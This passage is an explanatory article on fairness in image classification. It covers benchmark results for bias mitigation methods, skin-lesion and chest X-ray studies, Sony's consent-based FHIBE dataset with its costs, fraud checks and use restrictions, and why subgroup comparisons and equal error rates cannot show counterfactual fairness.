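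In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) addressed both problems. They tuned ordinary training and 13 other methods separately on each of seven image datasets, which took more than 10,000 GPU hours. They left out counterfactual fairness because most datasets have no causal graph.

They also asked whether a method harms anyone. A classifier can close a gap by getting worse for the better-off group, and one that gives everybody the same answer satisfies demographic parity perfectly. Tan and colleagues therefore checked whether each group did better or worse than with ordinary training. The table counts datasets, using results on test images:

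| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-off group better | Both groups worse | Only the better-off group better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrastive training | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bias mimicking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Adversarial removal | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate classifiers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
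| Penalty on the gap | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Random augmentation makes random changes, such as rotations, to the training images. It was not designed for fairness and needs no group labels. Contrastive training moves the features of people with the same true label closer together, regardless of group. With careful tuning, adversarial removal looks better than it did in 2024, but on three datasets it improved results for the better-off group and worsened them for the other.

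Tan and colleagues recommend trying augmentation first. It made the classifiers better, though many of the improvements were tiny, such as 0.15 points of accuracy on CelebA. The accuracy gap between the groups grew on five of the seven datasets, for example from 0.9 to 1.4 points on FairFace.

To reduce gaps between groups, a developer can penalize them. On CelebA, such a penalty raised the equalized-odds score from 81.9 to 93.9 out of 100, but accuracy fell by one point and the worse-off group lost 0.6 points. Such trade-offs are hard to predict. Developers choose settings using validation images, but this penalty's results fell into the same category on the validation and test images for only two of the seven datasets.

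Results on an artificial attribute also don't reliably predict results on people. One of the seven datasets, Waterbirds, contains images of birds in front of land or water, with the background as the "sensitive" attribute. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but not on the datasets of people. For example, retraining only the last layer (DFR) raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 89.8% but lowered it on FairFace from 66.8% to 63.2%.

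### Medical images

Tan and colleagues included two collections of skin lesion images, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, in their tests, and the classifier had to recognise malignant lesions. On HAM10000, bias mimicking raised the AUC from 88.4% to 89.5% and reduced the gap between younger and older patients from 4.1 to 3.0 points. On Fitz17k, it raised the AUC from 89.7% to 91.0% and reduced the gap between lighter and darker skin from 2.9 to 2.3 points. Adversarial removal increased the gap on HAM10000 to 6.2 points and lowered the AUC for the worse-off group by 3 points.

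*Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies for chest X-rays, including unaltered images, balanced sampling and networks that edit traces of the attribute out of the X-ray. With unaltered images, the median gap in AUC was 5.2 points between age groups and 3.1 points between the sexes. The six strategies did not differ significantly in how much the AUC varied between groups (p = 0.32), but they did differ in the AUC of the worst-off group, which was lowest with one of the editing networks.

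Developers can also intervene earlier, when software reconstructs an image from the scanner's raw data. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tried this and reduced bias by sex by a median of 16.5%, which it calls modest compared with the original bias. Results varied by disease and attribute.

### Photographs of people who agreed to take part

All these comparisons need test images with reliable group labels, but most face collections lack self-reported labels, and their subjects never agreed to take part. CelebA-CF and LFW-CF are built from such collections, and *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* reports that no ethical review took place.

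Sony AI released an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in November 2025. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. The paid participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, along with their hair, pose and surroundings. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony will then try to replace their pictures. Annotators marked the outlines of faces and bodies, so developers can test many kinds of software on the same people.

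Researchers do not always need the subjects' consent to use self-reported labels. *UFPR-PEs* (2026) is a Brazilian face recognition dataset with self-declared race or colour, built from public data on politicians. A university ethics committee approved it, but the researchers are not allowed to display the full collection publicly. They obtained written consent from the people whose pictures appear in the paper.

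Xiang and colleagues tested models for eight tasks, such as finding faces and estimating poses. The models tended to do best on people who were 18 to 29, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry, and worst on those who were 50 or older, had darker skin or had African ancestry. The pattern varied between models. One face detector did worst on lighter-skinned men with African ancestry, and another did worst on men with European ancestry and a medium skin tone.

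The detailed labels also helped to explain some of the gaps:

- Face detectors found women more reliably than men. For one detector, part of the reason was that more men were bald.
- Software that divides a face into regions did worse on older people, largely because it handled grey or white facial hair badly.
- Face verification was less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more from picture to picture.

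These explanations suggest specific fixes. For example, a developer can make face verification robust to changes in hairstyle without collecting more photographs of women. But the explanations are based on correlations, so another feature that correlates with hairstyle could be causing the bias.

Software that detects people was more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET, an earlier web-based dataset. Much of the variation depended on how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE images showing most of the body, accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone, though the smaller sample also makes a real difference harder to detect.

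In a test of CLIP, which matches captions to pictures, the model chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of men and 38% of women. It often got the gender wrong for men with long hair.

### Limits of FHIBE

Collecting the photographs cost about $308,500, and checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. That comes to about $74 per published photograph, not counting the work of 25 staff. At that price, a collection the size of CelebA would cost about $15 million.

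FHIBE's sample does not represent the world's population. Africa accounts for 44.7% of the photographs and Europe for 4.4%, and older people are scarce. The photographs are also less varied than those in large web collections, and many models did better on FHIBE than on those collections, so it may understate how often a model fails in practice.

Payment also attracted fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 photographs that looked as if someone else had submitted them. They then searched online for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 (3.5%), though some of these people may have posted the pictures themselves. If the rate was the same among the 1,617 people they did not check, about 57 more suspicious cases remained.

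Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, state that users may not train models on the photographs, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. Users may not infer the subjects' race or gender, so an auditor cannot use FHIBE to find out where the attribute shows in an image. They also may not use FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement or certain high-risk applications in areas such as work, education and immigration. This excludes many of the systems people worry about most, possibly including the hiring classifier from the first section.

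### How quickly groups become too small

FHIBE's labels include 5 age groups, 6 pronoun categories, 20 ancestry regions and 6 skin tones, which make 3,600 possible combinations. Only 1,234 occur, with a median of nine photographs each. The main participants supplied six photographs each on average, so a combination with nine photographs may include only one or two people.

To see what this does to a comparison, suppose the 1,981 people were evenly divided and a model made errors on 10% of them. With n people in each of two groups, the margin of error for the difference between their error rates is

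z × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / n)

For a single comparison at 95% confidence, z is 1.96. An auditor who compares every pair of groups needs a stricter threshold, because some pairs will differ by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Xiang and colleagues used, divides the usual 5% by the number of pairs.

| Division | Groups | People in each | Margin for one pair | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
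| Two pronouns | 2 | 990 | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| And five age groups | 10 | 198 | 5.9 points | 9.8 points |
| And five ancestry regions | 50 | 40 | 13 points | 28 points |
| And six skin tones | 300 | 7 | 32 points | 80 points |

With 50 groups, one group's error rate would have to be about 28 percentage points above another's before the auditor could rule out chance. With 300, the formula is no longer reliable, and hardly any real difference would be large enough to detect. FHIBE's groups also vary widely in size, so many are smaller than the averages used here. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people, which leaves the rarest combinations untested, but they still found the largest differences when they combined several attributes.

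### What equal error rates cannot show about one person

Comparing groups, even very large ones, would not show how a classifier would have treated a particular person if their sex had been different. Suppose a smile classifier is wrong about women with short hair and men with long hair, and right about everyone else. If 10% of women have short hair and 10% of men have long hair, among both smiling and unsmiling people, the error rate is 10% for both sexes and the DEO is zero, so group-based training would have no gap to correct.

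If we change each person's sex but keep their hair and expression, the classifier's predictions go from wrong to right for short-haired women and from right to wrong for long-haired women. Every prediction for men also reverses, so the counterfactual disparity is 100%. A classifier that instead fails on the 10% of photographs with poor lighting, regardless of who is in them, would have the same error rates but a counterfactual disparity of zero.

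Labels for hair length would reveal the first classifier's bias, because it would be wrong about every short-haired woman and no short-haired man. But this comparison is between different people. It shows what the classifier would have predicted for a particular woman had she been a man only if nothing else that affects the classifier differs between her and the men, and a photograph contains far more than anyone has labelled.
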